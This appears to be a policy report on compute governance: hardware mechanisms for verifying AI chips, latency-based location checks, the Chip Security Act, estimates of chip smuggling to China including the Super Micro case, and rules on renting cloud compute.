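| FLOP counter on the chip | Needs R&D | Knowledge of how much a chip has computed |
| Off-switches and licenses enforced by hardware | Needs R&D | The ability to stop a chip |
| Cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | A veto over large runs |

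Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty (FLOP counters, proof of training and hardware off-switches) are also the least mature. Regulators are much closer to learning where a chip is than what it has computed. He based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so chip firms may privately be further along.

According to Ansari, the secure mode on Nvidia's AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. A single chip could therefore provide attestation for a small test, but not for a frontier training run, which uses thousands of chips together.

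The most complete design in his survey is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, by Petrie and colleagues. A second processor, housed in a tamper-proof enclosure, monitors every instruction and all data entering or leaving the AI chip. This processor could count FLOP, record hashes of the training data, and show that a chip had not performed a forbidden operation. If someone breaks into the enclosure, it erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Nobody has published how much the second processor would slow the chip down.

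Another design by Petrie would scatter about 10,000 small locks across the chip, each with its own license check. With 40,000 transistors each, the locks would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a lock that also has defenses against physical attack.

But he doesn't think the hardware has to be perfect. A state's laboratory could probably defeat the protections on one chip, but repeating the work on thousands would be implausibly expensive. He worries more about someone planting a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run. For treaties, he recommends the nuclear inspectors' standard that cheating should leave evidence. This works for the covertly adversarial case, where a state wants to remain in good standing, but does little about a state willing to cheat openly.

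### How a location check works

Location checks have advanced furthest since 2024, partly because they can run on chips that already exist. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its secret key and replies, and the server measures the time, t, that the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, at speed c, so the distance d between them satisfies

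d ≤ c × t ÷ 2.

Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal traveled at most 1,500 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 750 kilometers of the server. All of mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 13 milliseconds can't be in mainland China.

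In practice, signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and network equipment adds delays. Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, expects country-level accuracy, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimates accuracy of about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Accuracy of 20 miles isn't enough to distinguish central Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, but it is usually enough to distinguish either from China.

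A fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, because network congestion or an owner's deliberate interference can also delay it. A chip that is broken, in storage or offline doesn't reply at all. Regulators need another way to follow up on slow or missing replies, such as an inspection, or they will end up punishing owners for poor connections. The check also locates the secret key, not the chip itself, so it is only as reliable as the hardware protecting that key.

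Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is, which is the first of the four questions that "detectable" combines. It can't identify the owner, the user or the workload, and a chip in an approved data center passes the check no matter who is logged in to it.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia now has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. It combines data from the customer's servers with the delay in their communications to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, but gave no start date. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports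 that the tool monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

Even if each of those chips counted as two H100-equivalents, they would make up about 1% of the 20.2 million sold through 2025. The requirement also applies to customers who buy openly. It could still help catch diversion, because a chip that leaves a declared data center will stop reporting or report from the wrong place. Nvidia or the government can then ask where it went.

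Congress may soon require such a check. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Commerce could choose between software checks, on-site audits and other methods. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that the text specifies "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so an owner who knew the schedule could prepare.

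As of December 5, 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, agreed on December 3 to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Congress had not yet released the final text.

The bill takes up only part of what CNAS proposed. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors it, had told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The draft described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* keeps the tracking, avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches, and leaves throttling chips for a later study. The March version also refers to techniques feasible on the day the law takes effect. It would therefore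 spread existing location checks without requiring anyone to develop the hardened module that CNAS considered the main technical challenge.

### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia staff privately told him the requirements were feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, the staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. His account is secondhand, but it is easier to believe because Nvidia decided to impose its own tool on customers three weeks later. The objection that tracking is untested is harder to dismiss, because Nvidia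 has not shown that its tool works against an owner who is trying to fool it.

The direct cost of location checks looks small. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne of several dozen servers and less than $1 million over several years. Hardened chips would cost far more to develop, so CNAS proposed rewarding firms that build in the security features with access to export markets, for instance by relaxing controls for them. At least one seller seems open to such a bargain. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips.

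Security is a more serious objection, because any channel that lets a manufacturer disable a chip is also a target for attackers. CNAS replies that its scheme needs no secret monitoring or back doors, since users would make claims about their own work and others would check those claims. The draft that CSIS describes would forbid features that weaken cybersecurity and would make Commerce responsible for keeping exploitable flaws out of the mechanisms. These safeguards are a reasonable answer for location checks, which don't need to control the chip, but a weaker one for operating licenses, which are meant to turn chips off.

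Foreign buyers would also find licenses the harder feature to accept. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote disablement because it would concentrate power in a few chip-producing states, above all the United States. He points out that the IAEA works with its members' consent and can't switch off their reactors remotely. CNAS can reply that broad export bans also damage trust, and that licenses would allow narrower restrictions. Petrie and colleagues suggest sharing the power by requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve a chip's license, but nobody has yet built such an arrangement.

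## Smuggled chips and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, giving buyers and sellers a strong reason to hide where chips go. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

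Even the low figure of 290,000 H100s is enough for frontier training. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 50 days. But someone would first have to gather them in one place, and smuggled chips go to many different buyers.

### Counting chips that nobody tracked

Epoch combined two separate estimates. The first starts with alleged cases of *diversion*, which means moving a chip from its declared buyer or location to one that export rules forbid. The cases Epoch collected from indictments and news reports add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that. Epoch then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

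The second estimate is based on resale inside China, where selling controlled chips is legal, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. Epoch multiplied the probable number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers.

| Estimate | Largest uncertainty | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
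|---|---|---|---|
| From diversion | Share of smuggling that anyone has detected | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale | Number of dealers and sales per dealer | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | Both | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't fully independent, since some of the same chips probably appear in both. Epoch acknowledges that the combined range is narrower partly because Epoch averaged the two sets of simulated results.

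Epoch assumes that investigators and reporters have detected between 10% and 80% of chip diversion, with a median of 25%. It had no direct evidence for this range and relied partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total number of smuggled chips would be 1.25 times the known number if the true rate is 80%, and ten times the known number if it is 10%. Most of the uncertainty about the scale of smuggling therefore comes from not knowing how detectable it is.

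Sales figures can't settle the question, because a smuggled chip still counts in Nvidia's revenue as a sale to whoever ordered it. Very little smuggling shows up in public trade records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the sum in the Super Micro case. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low.

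### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the California server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives the prosecutors' account and stresses that all of it is allegation.

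Prosecutors allege that the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and a shipping firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The government specifically alleges that at least $510 million worth reached China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth was diverted in total.

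Super Micro's compliance staff went to audit the servers in August 2025, and Commerce Department inspectors went later. Prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China and the conspirators set out thousands of non-working replicas in their place. The warehouse's surveillance cameras allegedly recorded the conspirators putting serial-number labels on the replicas before the Commerce visit. The Justice Department doesn't say whether the replicas fooled either group of inspectors.

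Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story. His plea doesn't establish the $2.5 billion figure or anyone else's guilt. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court when *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) was published. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Constantin also reports that about a week earlier, prosecutors in a separate case charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

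If the allegations are true, the weak point was relying on labels, which can be stuck on fakes. An inspector could instead switch on a server and check its chips' secret keys with the same kind of challenge that location checks use, to which a non-working replica can't reply. Testing a few servers at random would be enough, because if half of them were fakes, ten tests would miss all the fakes only about once in a thousand attempts. With a chip registry, the inspector would have known which keys to expect and who was supposed to have them. American rules required neither a registry nor such a check. Shavit's scheme, in which inspectors compare serial numbers, could have the same weakness unless they read the numbers from the chips electronically.

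A rough check of the buyer might have raised suspicion even sooner. Epoch counts the servers in this case as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw more than 100 megawatts if they used as much power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's site in Abilene. A data center that size is easy to see from a satellite. Prosecutors allege that the buyer had nowhere to store or use so many servers. The claim that the servers were in storage explained the missing data center, but an exporter could have asked for proof of a data center before shipping another billion dollars' worth of servers.

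Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports that Epoch cites. That leaves some 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch's model allows that none did. Without a record of each chip's movements, Nvidia's count couldn't show where the missing ones had gone.

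### Using chips without possessing them

Epoch's estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. When Epoch published the estimates in April 2026, American rules generally allowed such rentals unless the customer was on a sanctions list or the use was forbidden. The customer uses the chip over the internet without moving it, so it passes any check of its location.

The trade behind these rentals can be large. Aivres, a California company, exported about $3 billion worth of Nvidia servers to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The servers went to Megaspeed and Aolani, which own the chips in Malaysia and use them to provide AI cloud services to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, according to *CBS* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of American reporting.

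Ownership can be hard to establish too. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers, Aivres and RiCloud AI of San Jose, had Chinese owners. Aivres's parent company, the Chinese technology group Inspur, is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organizations subject to trade restrictions, but Aivres itself is not.

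C4ADS, which did the research for CBS, traced RiCloud to a parent company in Shenzhen. RiCloud had recently agreed to lease $120 million worth of Nvidia-powered servers to a Taiwanese whiskey company that had made $609,000 in profit the year before (Deutscher, 2026, *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners*). None of this proves a violation, and Kommersant notes that American authorities have not accused RiCloud or its parent of one. But the lease is nearly 200 times the customer's annual profit, which is a good reason to ask who will use the servers.

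Sellers need a license to export advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is based elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, confirmed this in guidance in 2026. But the seller has to find out who the ultimate parent is. C4ADS showed that an outsider can do this from public records, though it did so for individual companies that were already Nvidia customers.

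### What a cloud provider can see

A company that rents out chips can see much more than a satellite can. For billing and fraud prevention, it already records which chips a customer uses and for how many hours, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they use. Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as currently deployable. Adding bank-style identity checks on a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose would take some engineering and coordination but no new science.

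Chip-hours are a reasonable measure of how much a customer could have computed. At 40% of peak speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, takes about 6.9 million hours of H100 time. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer would trigger a warning set at half the EU's threshold after about 3.5 million hours.

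A customer who divided the same run equally among ten providers would use only 0.69 million hours at each and trigger no warning. The providers would notice only if they shared their records and recognized that ten differently named customers were the same company. Training across ten clouds has the technical difficulties of any distributed training, so customers who want to avoid that engineering would probably find it easier to hide behind a subsidiary.

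Chip-hours don't show what the chips were doing. To find out, a provider could use the classifiers that recognize AI training with 95% accuracy among cooperative users. These classifiers also use data on how busy the chips' processors and memory are. According to Ansari, they reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but they haven't been tested against evasion, and they are less accurate when a customer spreads training across several providers.

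Even with honest customers, 95% accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 95 of the training runs but also 495 other jobs, so only about one flag in six will be right. The provider can reduce the problem by examining only jobs that use thousands of chips. The method looks useful as a first filter, but it can't yet prove that a customer kept a rule.

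The provider that holds all this information also earns money from the customer. Megaspeed presumably knows who rents its chips, but whether a regulator finds out depends on the law and on the provider's honesty.

### Rules for rented compute

The United States briefly had a reporting rule for cloud companies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required reports on computing clusters that had fast internal networks and could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second. It also required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari considers it evidence that such reporting is administratively feasible, but nobody found out how complete the reports would be if a customer tried to avoid them. The reporting threshold was also high. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, a cluster needed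 100,000 chips to reach it, while a tenth as many could pass the EU's training threshold in a month.

A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on licensed chip sales to China includes a narrower identity check. It requires the company receiving the chips to screen its own remote users. This leaves the check to the buyer, whose honesty the American government would also want to verify.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, requires a license to send advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply significant amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Sellers and data centers must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau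 sees a higher risk of diversion, but companies with American parents are exempt from this second requirement if the necessary reports are filed. The rule took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule applies to shipments of chips, so an exporter has to judge in advance who will log in to them. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people in online shops and social media. Applying that exemption requires knowing what the chips are computing, which is the hardest of the four questions to answer. A Chinese customer could say it was running a recommender system, and the provider would need something like the untested classifiers to check.

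Signs of an effect appeared within days. Deutscher cites a CNBC report that companies had put an unusually large number of Nvidia chips up for sale, including thousands of the advanced B300. The sellers had apparently intended them for data centers with Chinese customers. This suggests that some companies expect the government to enforce the rule. The sales also mean that thousands of chips are about to change owners with no registry to record where they go.

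A statute would be harder to reverse than a regulation. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would bring remote access directly under export-control law, whereas the November rule relies on controls on chip exports.

### Two readings of the losses

Critics of compute governance can cite this record as evidence that physical chips are hard to keep track of. Smugglers may have moved hundreds of thousands of them past US export controls, and nobody knows the number to within a factor of five. Some of the strongest evidence for this view comes from people who favor more tracking. Fist, for example, co-wrote both the smuggling estimate and the CNAS proposal for controls built into chips.

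They reply that the United States never set up the system they proposed. It kept no registry of exported chips and ran no program of random inspections. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist recommended that BIS require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owners, which they thought it could do under its existing powers. BIS also had little money for enforcement. According to CNAS, smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. The White House had asked Congress to raise the agency's total budget from $191 million to $313 million.

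This reply is persuasive about the Super Micro case, where reading a few chips' keys would have exposed the replicas. It is weaker as a general defense, because never having been tried is no evidence that a system would work. Smugglers who allegedly prepared thousands of fake servers for an audit would also try to falsify registry entries. A registry would need keys that are hard to copy and inspectors who check them, and both would cost money that BIS did not have in 2025.

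Advocates also argue for renting because a provider can close a customer's account, whereas a seller has no control over a smuggled chip. Egan and Heim argue for this approach in their commentary *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*. This advantage depends on the provider knowing who the customer is and being willing to lose the business. An American cloud company under close supervision might meet both conditions, but an overseas company with hidden Chinese owners might not meet either. Closing an account also stops only future work, so the provider can't take back a trained model if the customer has already downloaded the weights.
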